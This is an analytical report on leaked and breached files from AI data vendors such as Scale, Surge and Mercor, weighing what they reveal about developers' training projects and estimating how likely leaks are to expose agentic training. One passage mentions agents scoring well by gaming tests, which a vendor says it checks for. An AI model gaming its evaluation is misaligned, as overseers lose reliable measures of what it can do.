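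Meta may have left because it no longer trusted the vendor's security, so its departure doesn't establish that the thieves had its training plans. Meta could also leave more easily than most clients, since it owned 49 percent of Scale. OpenAI kept its projects going, at least at first, which is weak evidence that the thieves did not have training plans.

Nobody outside these companies can say confidently which clients' material the thieves took, or whether it included project guidelines, contracts or finished data. Nolan wrote that reports of the breach compromising customers' datasets and details of their secret projects were unconfirmed. Mercor had a reason to play down the breach when it used the phrase "very limited", because it was seeking a $20 billion valuation two weeks later. But each customer has seen its own findings and could contradict a false statement, so Mercor also had some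 reason to be careful. Even if the phrase is accurate, the thieves could have taken something important, because a list of one client's projects would fit in a very small file.

### Comparing the three routes

| | Accidental exposure | Worker disclosure | Breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes | Scale AI and Surge AI, 2025 | Bard raters, 2023; Gemini raters, 2024; Project Lily, 2026 | Mercor, 2026 |
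| Who chooses what comes out | nobody at first, then reporters | the worker, then a reporter | the thieves |
| Time before the public learns of it | about 2 months to more than 2 years | about a week to six months, where the dates are clear | 6 days to learn of the theft; client material still unknown |
| Amount | 85 documents from Scale, one set of guidelines and a few files from Surge | one rule to most of one project | up to four terabytes, by the thieves' claim |
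| Who sees the material | anyone with the link, then readers | a reporter, and readers in part | the thieves and any buyers |

Worker disclosures are the most selective kind of leak, because a contractor typically sees one project and passes on the part that seems wrong. All three disclosures came with a complaint or worry about pay and deadlines, accuracy, or privacy. The accidental exposures weren't filtered this way, which is how a list of 700 conversation prompts for xAI ended up in the news. Such routine files are valuable to a monitor trying to learn what a developer's projects usually involve.

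Information comes out sooner through workers than through files, because workers complain about what they are doing now. The Bard raters started getting AI-related tasks in January 2023, and their instructions were public by July. Most of the dated files from Scale and Surge were at least a year old when reporters found them. It also helps when reporters ask for material. Cox's article invited prompt reviewers at OpenAI and Anthropic to get in touch, so what comes out next will depend partly on who replies.

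Another benefit of a reporter's involvement is that the company usually has to respond, whereas a thief has no reason to ask the client whether a file is genuine or what it was for. Google's remark about ratings, OpenAI's description of its privacy filter and Anthropic's confirmation that it uses human reviewers all came in reply to reporters' questions.

A breach could yield far more than the other routes, but the thieves want to be paid for the data. SecurityWeek described the Mercor data as up for auction. Kannegieter gave an alleged price of $1 million for nonexclusive use, which would let Lapsus$ sell the same files several times. Mercor was then paying its contractors more than that in a day. Kannegieter expected rival developers, especially in China, to try to get the data.

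It isn't clear whether anyone bought the stolen data. A developer that did would have good reason to keep quiet, since disclosing the purchase would mean admitting to buying stolen data and telling competitors what it had learned. A victim can also pay an extortion group not to publish. A more capable intruder might never have advertised the theft, a possibility that Kannegieter raises about Mercor but calls speculation. In any of these cases, a competitor or a criminal could know in detail what Mercor's clients had ordered without the public finding out.

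## How sure can an outsider be of whose project a file describes, and what it was for?

To conclude from a leaked file that Google, say, was training its chatbot in some skill, a reader has to be right that the project was Google's, that the file is genuine, that it reflects what Google wanted, and that Google used the results for training. If these four things are independent, a reader who is 80 percent sure of each should be only about 41 percent sure of the conclusion.

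### Logos and codenames

Scale referred to Google only as the "client" in its files on Project Bulba. Business Insider could still identify Google because one slide had its logo and a spreadsheet had "Bard" in its title. The logo is strong evidence, since Scale had no reason to put it on another company's project. Searching only for brand names could have pointed to the wrong company, because the instructions also mentioned GPT, the rival that contractors were supposed to beat.

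Contractors sometimes recognize a client from the work itself. Fortune (2025) relayed Business Insider's interviews with four people who reviewed conversations with Meta's chatbots through the data vendor Alignerr and Scale's platform Outlier. They knew the client was Meta, and they said unredacted personal data was more common in its projects than in similar ones for other companies. Many of the conversations came from Facebook and Instagram users, which probably made the client easy to identify.

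Many contractors never find out whose project they are working on or what it is for. Josh Dzieza's *You Could Be Next* (2026), a feature for The Verge and New York Magazine, draws on interviews with more than 30 data workers. One, whom Dzieza calls Katya, joined a Mercor project in which hundreds of people were writing prompts, ideal replies and rubrics. Nobody told her whose model it was or what the project was for. Another worker, Ernest, listened to slowed-down clips of people talking and marked to the millisecond when each person started and stopped. He assumed he was helping a chatbot hold a more natural conversation, but he didn't know. Workers who do learn the client's name are not allowed to tell anyone, even colleagues. One Mercor agreement let them say only that they were helping "to improve models for a top AI lab".

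An outsider may therefore have only a codename. According to Dzieza, about half a dozen AI companies buy this kind of data in bulk, so a blind guess would be right roughly one time in six. The odds may get worse as vendors add clients. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reported that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia next year and wants more Chinese developers as clients.

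Codenames can also mislead anyone trying to match one leak with another. Some workers are so afraid of breaking their agreements that they invent a second codename for public forums, so "Raven" becomes "Poe". Vendors' own names can mislead too. In November 2025, Mercor ended a project in which Lindsay, an illustrator, and about 5,000 others tagged Instagram videos for Meta at $21 an hour. It then invited them to a new project called Nova, which turned out to be the same job at $16. An outsider who saw both names would probably count two projects. Scale's tally of at least 21 projects for Meta could include such repeats.

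### Asking the model

A contractor chatting with the client's model can ask it who made it, and some of Scale's contractors identified their clients this way. This was not very reliable in 2024. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, tested 27 language models and found that seven misrepresented their identity. They also collected earlier examples, including one in which Bard, asked in Chinese, said that the Chinese company Baidu had developed it. They attributed these errors to the models making things up, and found no sign that one developer had copied another's model.

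Newer models are better at identifying themselves when asked directly. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), four models that reason before answering gave the right family name, such as Claude or Gemini, in 314 of 320 trials. In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) hid the question inside stories, puzzles and pictures. Across 16 models, the share of conversations in which a model flatly claimed a false identity ranged from zero to 82 percent. For the Chinese model Kimi, that share fell from 61 to 11 percent between one version and the next.

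Most contractors would ask the model directly what it is, so the good results are closer to their situation. But the model may not be public yet. Li and colleagues point out that a model learns its own name only if the developer teaches it, and a contractor might be testing an early version that hasn't had that training.

A model can truthfully name its maker and still point an outsider to the wrong client. In late 2024, people rating Google's Gemini noticed references to Anthropic's Claude in their tasks. Data Phoenix, an AI news site, reported that one answer read "I am Claude, created by Anthropic". The client was Google, which was comparing its model with a competitor's. If a task shows one model from the client and one from a rival, an outsider who can identify only one of them has a fifty-fifty chance of having found the client's.

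A better test compares a model's answers with those already collected from known models, instead of relying on its description of itself. *Forty Questions* (2026) describes a method that does this with one-word answers, such as a color or a fruit. Most models give the same popular answers, but each has a few odd ones that it keeps repeating. Forty answers were enough to identify the right model out of 94 in 92.5 percent of cases, and the method still worked when the model had been given background instructions.

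The method can only identify a model already in the collection, so it can't identify an unreleased one. It might still help, since the same work includes a test of whether one model derives from another. The contractor would also need a project that allowed free typing, and would have to ask the model for forty colors and fruits on a computer that, at Mercor at least, runs monitoring software.

### Whose instructions are they?

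Strangers could edit some of Scale's files, so someone could have planted a passage in them. For example, a contractor angry about unpaid work might have added an instruction to copy ChatGPT's answers word for word, then sent the link to a reporter. There is no sign that anyone did this. The revision history would show such an edit, but not the name of anyone who made it without signing in. A copy of the document starts a new history, and a screenshot has none, so a file still at the vendor's own address is better evidence than either.

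Forging 85 linked documents that agree with one another is much harder than forging one sentence. When Scale and Google objected to the Bulba story, they argued about what the comparisons were for, which also suggests that the comparisons happened.

A genuine file can still give a false idea of what the client wanted. When Business Insider asked Anthropic about Surge's list of permitted and barred websites, a spokesperson said that a vendor had created it "without our involvement". The spokesperson said Anthropic had been "unaware of its existence until today" and could not "validate the contents of the specific document".

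Anthropic's statement effectively confirms that the list came from one of its vendors, so the attribution is fairly safe. But it leaves open how the names were chosen. Someone at Surge may have drawn up the list alone, guessing at what a careful client would like. Or Anthropic may have given Surge a general instruction, such as to avoid sources that might cause legal trouble, and Surge turned it into a list of names that Anthropic never saw. Someone at Anthropic might also have discussed particular sites with Surge without the press office knowing. The statement is probably true to the company's knowledge, but Anthropic said it had learned of the document that day, which left too little time to ask everyone who had ever dealt with Surge.

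Whoever wrote the list, it affected the data contractors produced for Anthropic if they followed it. But it is much weaker evidence of Anthropic's intentions, and it doesn't prove that Anthropic chose to avoid The New York Times.

The same problem can arise with a document that the developer wrote itself, which is much harder to disown than a vendor's spreadsheet. eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children* covers internal Meta rules, obtained by Reuters, on what the company's chatbots could say. Meta confirmed the document was authentic, but called several sections "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said it had removed them. It didn't say which sections, though it acknowledged deleting those that allowed chatbots to flirt with children.

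Surge's safety guidelines are harder to place than either document. When the introduction refers to what "we allowed" before, "we" could mean Surge or a client whose rules Surge was passing on. Surge said the document was for internal research, but its spokesperson also said that "our models learn what dangerous looks like", which sounds like training. Surge is known for selling data rather than making chatbots, so it isn't obvious whose models these were.

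### Was Bulba training or evaluation?

Rollet's Business Insider story about Bulba led to a dispute about what the work was for. Scale and Google said that contractors had compared Bard's answers with ChatGPT's to evaluate Bard, not to train it, but Scale's documents referred to helping to "train" Bard. Some of the coverage left out this disagreement. The technology site Windows Central, for example, wrote that contractors had reportedly used ChatGPT "to train and improve" the chatbot.

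Google had already faced a similar dispute. Techzine reported that Gemini's raters had up to 30 minutes per prompt to decide whether Gemini or Anthropic's Claude gave the better answer. Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, said it compared models' outputs as part of evaluation and denied training Gemini on Anthropic's models.

The word "train" in Scale's documents is fairly weak evidence of what the work was for. People in this business use it for almost any work on a model, and one worker in Dzieza's feature tells acquaintances that he is "an AI trainer" because it sounds professional. A project manager writing instructions for contractors may not have known or cared what Google did with the results.

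Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, argued that evaluation can still shape a model. Most simply, a developer can see where its model loses and order data to fix the weakness. It can also use the scores to choose between versions. *Autorubric* (2026), which describes a tool for scoring answers against rubrics, gives a small example of the latter. The experimenters trained a model on one set of prompts and kept 81 others for evaluation only. They tested the model on those 81 every five steps and used the scores to pick the best of ten versions to report.

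The scores can also be used for training. In the same experiment, a second model graded each answer, and the grade served as the reward in reinforcement learning. The average score on the training prompts rose from 0.774 in the first pass to 0.825 in the third, then slipped. The grading cost about $12, so a developer with an evaluation rubric can cheaply try training on it.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) includes a version even closer to Bulba. A model compares each new answer with a reference answer, written by an expert or a stronger model, and gives it a score from 1 to 10 that becomes the reward. If Google had used GPT-4's answers as the references, comparing Bard with GPT-4 would have been a way to train Bard. Both works came out well after the project, and nothing in the reporting shows that Google did this in 2023. But they do show that a file of comparisons is compatible with either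 training or evaluation.

Scale's bonus for beating GPT-4 is better evidence of Bulba's purpose than the wording is. Someone who only wants to measure Bard needs an accurate assessment of the answers Bard actually gave, and paying people to produce better ones would spoil the measurement. So at least part of Bulba probably produced improved answers for Bard to learn from. Scale's comparison of 1,729 answers, however, looks like ordinary evaluation.

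Google's denial could still be true, because the company could have trained Bard on answers that contractors wrote after reading ChatGPT's, without using ChatGPT's output itself. The documents show that Google's vendor used ChatGPT as the standard in an effort to improve Bard, but not that any text written by ChatGPT entered Bard's training data. Such text could also have entered without Google's knowledge, because some contractors were submitting ChatGPT's reasoning as their own.

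The distinction may matter less than the companies' replies imply. A lawyer could argue that evaluating a model is part of developing it, so OpenAI's ban on using its output to develop competing models would cover evaluation too.

### What would raise confidence

Confirmation from the client is the best evidence of whose project a file describes and what it was for. SiliconANGLE's *Meta is developing chatbots that will send unsolicited messages to users* (2025) summarized Alignerr's guidelines for Project Omni, which Business Insider obtained in July 2025. The project was meant to teach Meta's chatbots to message people first and follow up on earlier conversations. Business Ghana's *Meta has found another way to keep you engaged* reported that Meta confirmed the main point, that it was testing follow-up messages.

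The evidence on Project Lily is nearly as solid, because Cox had both internal documents and a worker's account, and OpenAI responded to the substance of the report. Eight days later, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported on further internal documents and interviews with three contractors on various OpenAI projects. One document barred reviewers from using AI in their work. All three contractors confirmed the rule, and two said that people had lost their jobs for using AI.

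Workers can also describe what happened in practice, which project guidelines don't show even when the client has confirmed them. A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose answers at random or picked the worst one to sabotage the training.

A file from a second vendor working for the same developer would be stronger evidence than another dozen from the first. The 85 Scale documents make forgery less likely because they support one another, but if Scale misunderstood what Google wanted, all 85 could repeat the mistake. Contractors' accounts may not be independent either, since several people in one Slack channel can pick up the same wrong guess about the client.

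Reporters can also learn more from a client by asking narrower questions. It was easy for Google to deny training Bard on ChatGPT's output. Google would have found it harder to avoid saying whether Bard's training data included any answers that contractors wrote for Bulba.

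## Did any leak show an agent being trained?

No leaked document so far clearly describes an agent being trained. Meta's Chordus project, which became public in April 2026, probably comes closest, because Meta was teaching a model to check its answers against several websites. xAI's attempt to overtake a rival's coding model and OpenAI's collection of professionals' work each showed some signs of agentic training. Over the same period, vendors, investors and analysts openly described such training, usually in more detail than the leaks contained.

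### What agentic training looks like on paper

An agentic project gives the model tasks that take many steps, access to software or other tools, and a workspace that changes as the model acts. It also scores the model on what it achieved rather than how its answer reads. A project with only one of these features could easily be ordinary chatbot training. For instance, a rater can judge a chatbot's written reply by whether it solves the customer's problem, and a chatbot can use a tool to look up one exchange rate without pursuing any goal.

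Barber and Denain describe one environment that is a copy of a software project, saved at a point when some of its automatic tests fail. The model has to find and fix the bug, and an automatic grader then reruns the tests. A single page of instructions for that task would show all four features. Vendors often deliver such environments as Docker containers, which package software with everything it needs to run, so finding one in a leak would also be a strong sign of agent training.

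A reader who saw only the prompts could mistake agent training for chatbot training. Turing, which sells environments, built a practice calendar in which an agent schedules meetings while seeing only part of other people's calendars. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026), agents succeeded roughly 90 percent of the time when a task gave the calendar's exact identifier and roughly 40 percent when it described the calendar in ordinary language. A list of those harder tasks would look much like everyday requests to a chatbot. To tell them apart, a reader would need a description of the calendar software or of the check at the end of the task.

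Rules about conduct don't rule out agent training either. Stanciuc (2026), in *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*, reports that Plato, a startup that copies workplaces for AI labs, checks both an agent's result and how the agent got there, including whether it followed the rules. The company says this stops agents from scoring well by gaming the test. A rubric for an agent could therefore contain many rules about behavior during the task, though it would be odd for it to contain only rules about tone.

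### The episodes side by side

The table shows which of these features the published material points to in each episode. A project marked "None" could still have had some of them.

| Episode | When the work was done | When it became public | Route | Client | Kind of training | Features present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bard raters | January to July 2023 | July 2023 | worker disclosure | Google | ratings and written answers | none |
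| Project Bulba and Bard manuals | March 2023 to about February 2024 | June 2025 | accidental exposure | Google | comparisons and improved answers | none |
| Surge's safety guidelines | last updated July 2024 | July 2025 | accidental exposure | none named | safety ratings | none |
| Gemini raters | December 2024 | December 2024 | worker disclosure | Google | ratings | none |
| Project Xylophone | 2023 at the earliest | June 2025 | accidental exposure | xAI | spoken conversation | none |
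| Speech projects | not clear | May and June 2025 | accidental exposure, and one not clear | Meta | voice | none |
| Surge's website lists | not clear | July 2025 | accidental exposure | Anthropic | sources for prompts and answers | none |
| Project Omni | not clear | July 2025 | not clear | Meta | follow-up messages | none |
| Reviews of users' chats | not clear | 2025 | worker disclosure | Meta | ratings | none |
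| WebDev Arena project | February to July 2025 | July 2025 | not clear | xAI | web coding | scoring of the outcome |
| Instagram tagging | until November 2025 | 2026 | worker disclosure | Meta | labeled videos | none |
| Real work samples | about January 2026 | January 2026 | not clear | OpenAI | evaluation of agents | probably many steps |
| Project Stagecraft | spring 2026 | April 2026 | probably worker disclosure | OpenAI | written work tasks | probably many steps, possibly scoring of the outcome |
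| Project Chordus | until about April 2026 | April 2026 | worker disclosure | Meta | checking answers against web sources | probably tools and many steps |
| Theft from Mercor | up to March 2026 | March 2026 | breach | not clear | not public | not known |
| Project Lily and other OpenAI projects | 2026 | September 2026 | worker disclosure | OpenAI | ratings | none |

Project Omni doesn't belong with the borderline cases, even though its chatbot showed some initiative by messaging people first. The guidelines covered what a follow-up message should contain, and each message was a single piece of text. Ordinary software could decide when to send it.

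Chat projects appear in recent leaks as well as old ones. The OpenAI contractors who spoke to 404 Media in September 2026 were still rating and reviewing text, and their projects could include more than ten thousand people, according to an internal document that Cox saw. Developers evidently still want a lot of this data, so a 2026 leak about a chatbot doesn't suggest that its maker has no agentic projects.

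### xAI and the WebDev Arena

In July 2025, Business Insider reported that xAI had contractors on Scale's platform Outlier working to "beat" Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on WebDev Arena, a public ranking.

On WebDev Arena, a visitor types a request, such as "build a basic chess game", and two randomly chosen models each write the code for it. The site runs both results side by side, and the visitor picks the better one. Willison points out in *WebDev Arena* that the ranking covers only a narrow part of web development, because the models have to use React, TypeScript and Tailwind.

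The site ranks models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the votes, which gives each model a strength. A model with strength *a* should win a fraction *a*/(*a* + *b*) of its contests against a model with strength *b*. *WebDev Arena*, published by LMArena, which runs the ranking, put Claude 3.7 Sonnet first, with an average win rate of 76 percent. Against a single opponent, that rate would mean Claude was about three times as strong (0.76 divided by 0.24). If Grok was near the middle of the field, xAI was therefore trying to close a large gap.

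According to AI CERTs' *Grok 3 Overtakes Coding Leaderboards Amid Benchmark Scrutiny*, a secondhand account, the contractors allegedly supplied prompts resembling those visitors typed into the arena. Critics called this "hillclimbing" and worried that a model trained on such prompts would climb the ranking without getting better at other programming. LMArena's chief executive replied that collecting data through contractors is a normal part of building a model. The AI researcher Sara Hooker thought the prestige of rankings could distort what developers work on. Both could be right, since a normal practice can still make a ranking less informative.

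It isn't clear how Business Insider got the documents. They may have been among Scale's open Google Docs, which mentioned a coding project for xAI, or a contractor may have passed them on.

The project had only one of the four features. Visitors judge the outcome, meaning how the finished page looks and works. But the arena's model answers one request with one piece of code. It doesn't test the page and fix problems such as a broken button. If xAI trained Grok for the contest as the site ran it at the time, the company was training a model to write better code in a single attempt.

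By June 2026, the successor ranking run by Arena (2026), formerly LMArena, included multi-step agentic coding and tool use. A developer that paid contractors to help it top that ranking would probably be training an agent, even if its guidelines used much the same words as xAI's.

### OpenAI and Handshake AI

In January 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI and Handshake AI, the data business of the job site Handshake, were collecting real work from contractors to evaluate agents. This is the only episode in which the stated purpose involved agents. That purpose was evaluation, not training, though a developer can also train on evaluation data, as the dispute over Bulba showed.

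OpenAI already had a public test of this kind, called GDPval. SemiAnalysis describes it as more than 1,000 tasks from 44 occupations, written with experts who had 14 years' experience on average. A model might have to file a tax return for a fictitious person or prepare slides for a resort. Many tasks take a person several hours. Experts choose between the model's work and a human professional's, without necessarily knowing how the model produced it. The Handshake project may have been meant to extend or replace this test.

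Preparing a tax return takes many steps, but the task file could be the same whether or not the model works as an agent. OpenAI could paste the documents into a prompt and ask for the finished return in a single answer, or it could give the model a folder, a spreadsheet program and an hour to work. OpenAI makes that choice after Handshake has delivered the data, so the contractor's contribution doesn't show which it chose.

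On 1 April 2026, Business Insider described a larger project by the same two companies, called Project Stagecraft. About 3,000 to 4,000 freelancers were writing tasks from occupations as different as livestock farming, music composition and flying passenger aircraft. Digital Today, summarizing the story, reports that each contractor was to set up a "job persona" based on personal experience and then write a prompt as if asking a colleague to do real work. The prompt had to spell out the persona's situation and goals, the reference material and the finished work expected.

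Shopifreaks' *OpenAI Is Paying Freelancers $50-$500/Hour to Train ChatGPT on Niche Professions* (2026) calls these tasks "realistic work simulations". The instructions as reported describe a written scenario with no software for the model to operate, unlike the simulated workspaces that Plato sells.

Stagecraft was at least a serious investment. The minimum pay was $50 an hour, so 3,000 people working ten hours a week would cost $1.5 million a week before Handshake's fee. Handshake reviewed each submission twice, and OpenAI reviewed it a third time before using it for training. OpenAI's involvement makes Stagecraft's guidelines better evidence of what the client wanted than Surge's list of websites, which Anthropic said it had never seen.

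beSpacific's *Inside the OpenAI project where freelancers train ChatGPT* quotes Business Insider's statement that it reviewed dozens of pages of project documents, including step-by-step instructions, and spoke to a contractor. The documents most likely came from a contractor too.

Stagecraft's tasks are long and end in a concrete deliverable, which suits an agent but would also suit a chatbot that writes long answers. Perhaps the best guess is that OpenAI wanted the tasks for both, and that any agentic use of them took place on its own computers.

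### Chordus

Chordus became public because of the theft from Mercor, though not through the stolen files. Wired's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach* (2026) describes it as a Meta project "to teach AI models to use multiple internet sources to verify their responses". The reporters learned that a project lead had told staff in the project's Slack channel that Mercor was "currently reassessing the project scope". Nobody had told the contractors exactly why the work had stopped, and those assigned to Meta's projects couldn't log hours until it resumed, which gave them good reason to talk to a reporter.

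Meta may have been training a model to do its own web searches. The model would draft an answer, search for sources, read them, notice that two disagreed, and search again before correcting the draft. That takes several steps and a tool, and each result affects what the model does next. Barber and Denain list searching documents as one of the actions when they explain what an environment is. Each search would change the information in front of the model, though not the websites.

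Chordus could also have been a more ordinary project in which contractors rated whether an answer agreed with a handful of sources already attached to it. Google's raters were doing something similar in 2023. Wired's wording fits this version less well, because a model that learns "to use" internet sources presumably has to find them. But one sentence in a news story is weak evidence, and it doesn't describe how Mercor's contractors scored the work.

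If Meta was training a search agent, it was a limited one that could waste a user's time or repeat a false claim from a bad website, but couldn't send money to the wrong customer. People who worry about autonomous systems would learn more from a project in which the model could change things for other people, but no leak has described one.

Neither Mercor nor Wired described any agent or environment project in the stolen files. Some commentators on the theft mention such projects among the exposed material, but they appear to have inferred this from what Mercor sells.

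### What was public without a leak

Before Chordus came out, the business press had already reported that developers were spending heavily on simulated workplaces. In September 2025, TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley bets big on 'environments' to train AI agents* cited a report by The Information that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. That is roughly Hovde's estimate of a leading company's entire annual budget for data annotation. Anthropic may have ended up spending more or less than the amount discussed.

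In January 2026, SemiAnalysis compared the buyers. It thinks Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies, is often a new company's first customer, and makes them follow its own technical formats in most domains. It believes OpenAI buys from fewer vendors but spends more on data overall. It reports that separate research teams do the buying at Google DeepMind, mainly for coding and for operating a computer. These are analysts' estimates, and SemiAnalysis doesn't name its sources for most of them. But no vendor leak has allowed such a comparison, because each one shows only part of one vendor's work.

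The press has also named applications that models are learning to use. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Developing AI 'Co-Workers'* lists Salesforce for customer records, Zendesk for customer support and Cerner for health records. The Information's *'Reinforcement Learning Gym' Startup* covers Fleet, which sells copies of applications such as Salesforce and Excel. Fleet's annualized revenue rose from $1 million in late 2025 to more than $60 million a few months later.

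Fleet calculates that figure by multiplying its latest quarter's revenue by four, so it took in about $15 million in three months. That would buy 750 simple copied websites at $20,000 each, or 50 elaborate ones at roughly $300,000, the price one of Barber and Denain's interviewees quoted for a good copy of Slack. Fleet, a two-year-old company, presumably sold a mixture, along with tasks for agents to practice on them.

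Vendors also advertise this work. iMerit's *Environments and Training Data for RL Gyms* offers working environments with realistic tools, expert-written "missions" and scoring rubrics for training the most advanced models. Halluminate, which builds environments for financial work, published a test in August 2026 with 88 problems based on the checks a buyer makes before acquiring a company. The agent works on a simulated desktop, sometimes for hundreds of steps, and several kinds of automatic check verify the result. A public web page describes all four features. Halluminate published the test as a benchmark, but says on the same site that its environments train frontier models.

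The newest deals suggest that the market is still growing. *micro1 commits $1bn to company data for AI agents, financed by Citi* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that micro1 would spend $1 billion within 12 months on company data for training agents. This is more than three times the annualized revenue Sacra estimated for micro1 in April, so micro1 and its lenders must expect a lot of demand. *This startup pivoted from EdTech into AI, and just hit $100M ARR* (Butcher, 2026) reported that the French startup OOAK has reached $100 million in annual revenue by selling "real-world training data" to leading labs, though that phrase could mean data for training agents or something quite different.

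Job advertisements show some of what the leaks don't. Barber and Denain point to postings by xAI and Anthropic for people to build environments in-house. Some developers also announce what they are doing. OpenAI aims to have an autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. SemiAnalysis reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its model V3.2 on 24,667 coding tasks taken from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. That is a more exact count of training tasks than any vendor leak has provided.

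Most of these sources have a reason to exaggerate. Startups want investors to believe that demand is huge, and The Information's figures for Fleet came from a person familiar with its fundraising. The amounts could be very inaccurate, but it seems much less likely that dozens of firms are making up the same product, or that experienced lenders and the labs' own recruiters are all mistaken about it.

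### What the leaks added

The leaks linked named clients to particular skills more clearly than public advertisements did. A public advertisement from Handshake invites agents and business managers of artists, performers and athletes to evaluate what AI models produce in their field, but it doesn't name the client. Someone who collected hundreds of these advertisements could work out which occupations interested Handshake's customers, but not which customer wanted which. The Stagecraft documents identified OpenAI as the client, gave the number of contractors and the form of the tasks, and showed that OpenAI meant to train on them.

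The xAI documents named the competitor and the ranking that xAI wanted to beat, a motive the company probably would not have announced. Other reporting revealed more about how xAI trained its coding models. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI reportedly trained its coding models on Claude outputs*, which summarizes a story in The Information, xAI spent months training a coding model directly on Claude's answers. After Anthropic cut off xAI's official access in January 2026, xAI's engineers carried on through personal accounts and an intermediary.

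The leaks revealed little about agentic training, and Surge is the clearest example. Contrary Research, which writes about companies for investors, reports that Surge began moving towards agents in 2024 and by September 2025 had an internal organization dedicated to building environments. The Surge files that became public in July 2025 concerned safety rules and approved websites, and did not show this change.

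A leaked set of guidelines for an agentic project could still be very informative, because the rules an agent has to follow aren't public. Plato says it checks whether agents follow the rules but doesn't publish them, so an outsider can't find out whether an agent loses points for spending a customer's money without asking or for reading files it didn't need. Surge's guidelines on similar questions, for a chatbot that couldn't take actions, ran to 83 pages.

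## How much agentic training would leaks catch?

Developers were openly buying data for agentic training, but the leaks showed almost none of it, so leaks evidently miss a good deal. A rough calculation can suggest how much they miss, and how reassured an observer should be when nothing leaks about a particular developer.

### Five steps to a published leak

A leak reveals an agentic training project only if the developer used an outside vendor, the files became accessible, someone found and published them, readers could identify the client, and the content showed agentic training. The chance that a leak reveals a given project is the product of the probabilities of these five steps, each conditional on the earlier ones.

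The inputs below are invented for illustration. The first column describes a developer that sends most of its agentic projects to vendors with ordinary security. The second describes a careful developer that does four-fifths of this work itself and chooses vendors that rarely leak files.

| | Ordinary developer | Careful developer |
|---|---|---|
| Project uses an outside vendor | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Files become reachable | 0.3 | 0.05 |
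| Someone finds and publishes them | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Readers can name the client | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Content shows agentic training | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All five, for one project | 1.7% | 0.07% |
| At least one catch in 20 independent projects | 29% | 1.4% |

Each of the ordinary developer's chances is at least one in five, but together they give a project only about a one in 60 chance of being caught. If the developer runs 20 such projects, each has a 98.3 percent chance of escaping notice. The chance that all 20 escape is 0.983^20, or about 71 percent, which leaves about a 29 percent chance that at least one is caught.

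An error in any input changes the result. If someone found and published reachable files 40 percent of the time instead of 20 percent, the chance of catching at least one of the 20 projects would rise to about half.

### Projects that share a vendor

The 29 percent figure is calculated as if the 20 projects leak independently. But projects at the same vendor tend to leak together, because the vendor has one way of sharing files and one set of managers deciding whether to lock them. One open file can also lead a reporter to the rest, as it did at Scale.

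In the extreme case, the developer outsources every project to one vendor, whose files are either all open or all locked, and a reporter who finds one project finds them all. The chance that the files are open and someone finds them is 0.3 × 0.2, or 6 percent, so the chance of catching at least one project falls from 29 percent to about 6 percent. When a leak does happen, five or six agentic projects come out at once, so the average number caught is still about a third of a project. If the developer instead splits its projects evenly among four vendors of this kind, the chance of catching at least one is about 18 percent.

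Rival developers also share vendors. Google, Meta and OpenAI were all customers of Scale, according to Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (2025). Seeing no leak about any of the three is less than three separate pieces of evidence, because Scale may have kept the relevant files locked.

### What silence is worth

If 100 of 200 developers each run 20 independent agentic projects and the other 100 run none, an observer who picks a developer at random should be 50 percent sure that it runs such projects. Using the ordinary developer's chances, about 29 of the first 100 will have at least one project leak and 71 won't. None of the second 100 will, assuming nobody mistakes a chatbot project for an agentic one. That makes 171 developers with no leak, 71 of which run agentic projects, so an observer who sees no leak should lower the estimate from 50 percent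 to about 42 percent.

If all the outsourced projects are at one vendor, the estimate falls only to about 48 percent. For the careful developer, it stays at 49.7 percent even with 20 independent projects.

An ordinary developer would have to be running about 130 independent projects for the absence of leaks to lower the estimate from 50 percent to 10. An observer also has to know roughly how many projects the developer would be running. Leaks would expose a developer that trained agents through two large contracts less often than one that used 20 small ones, even if both did the same amount of training.

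A starting estimate of 50 percent is too low for the largest American developers, given press reports of their spending on environments. Someone who starts at 95 percent and sees no leak should end at about 93. The absence of a leak matters most for developers about which little else is known. It is also stronger evidence about past training than about current training, because files can take a year or two to surface.

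An absence of leaks is harder to interpret because outsiders may have no other evidence to check. A government that suspected a country of enriching uranium could look for a plant as well as wait for an informer. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that AI research appears harder to detect than its historical analogues, because chips and data centers are the only inputs with a notable physical footprint and the research needs relatively few chips. A vendor's rubrics and copied websites have no such footprint.

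### Comparing the inputs with known leaks

The 0.8 for using an outside vendor is hard to check because developers don't publish how much data they make themselves. Besides its projects at Scale, for example, xAI had a team of about 1,500 "AI tutors" working on Grok, according to Al-Sibai's *Fire in the Hole*. That article relies on Slack screenshots leaked to Business Insider, so in-house work can leak too. The calculation assumes that in-house work never leaks, which makes its answer slightly too low.

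The next two inputs together give a 6 percent chance that someone finds and publishes a project's files, and the Scale files offer a rough check on that figure. Business Insider described the contents of perhaps two to five of Scale's 31 or more projects for xAI and Meta, or 6 to 16 percent. That range applies to a vendor whose files had already come out, and only three of the six large vendors with published revenue estimates (Scale, Surge and Mercor) had an accidental exposure or a breach between June 2025 and March 2026. Halving the range to account for this gives 3 to 8 percent. The made-up 6 percent is at least plausible, though this check uses one vendor's files and a very small group of firms.

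Coverage also depends heavily on a few reporters. Business Insider broke eight of the 16 known episodes since 2023. Six other American publications broke seven more, and the thieves advertised the theft from Mercor. If Business Insider had assigned its reporters to another subject in the summer of 2025, the public might know about half as many projects. Reporters also choose what to publish, and Google's vendor telling contractors to beat ChatGPT made a better story than 300 simulated refunds would. An agentic project may therefore be less likely than a chatbot project to get into print, even when both sets of files are open.

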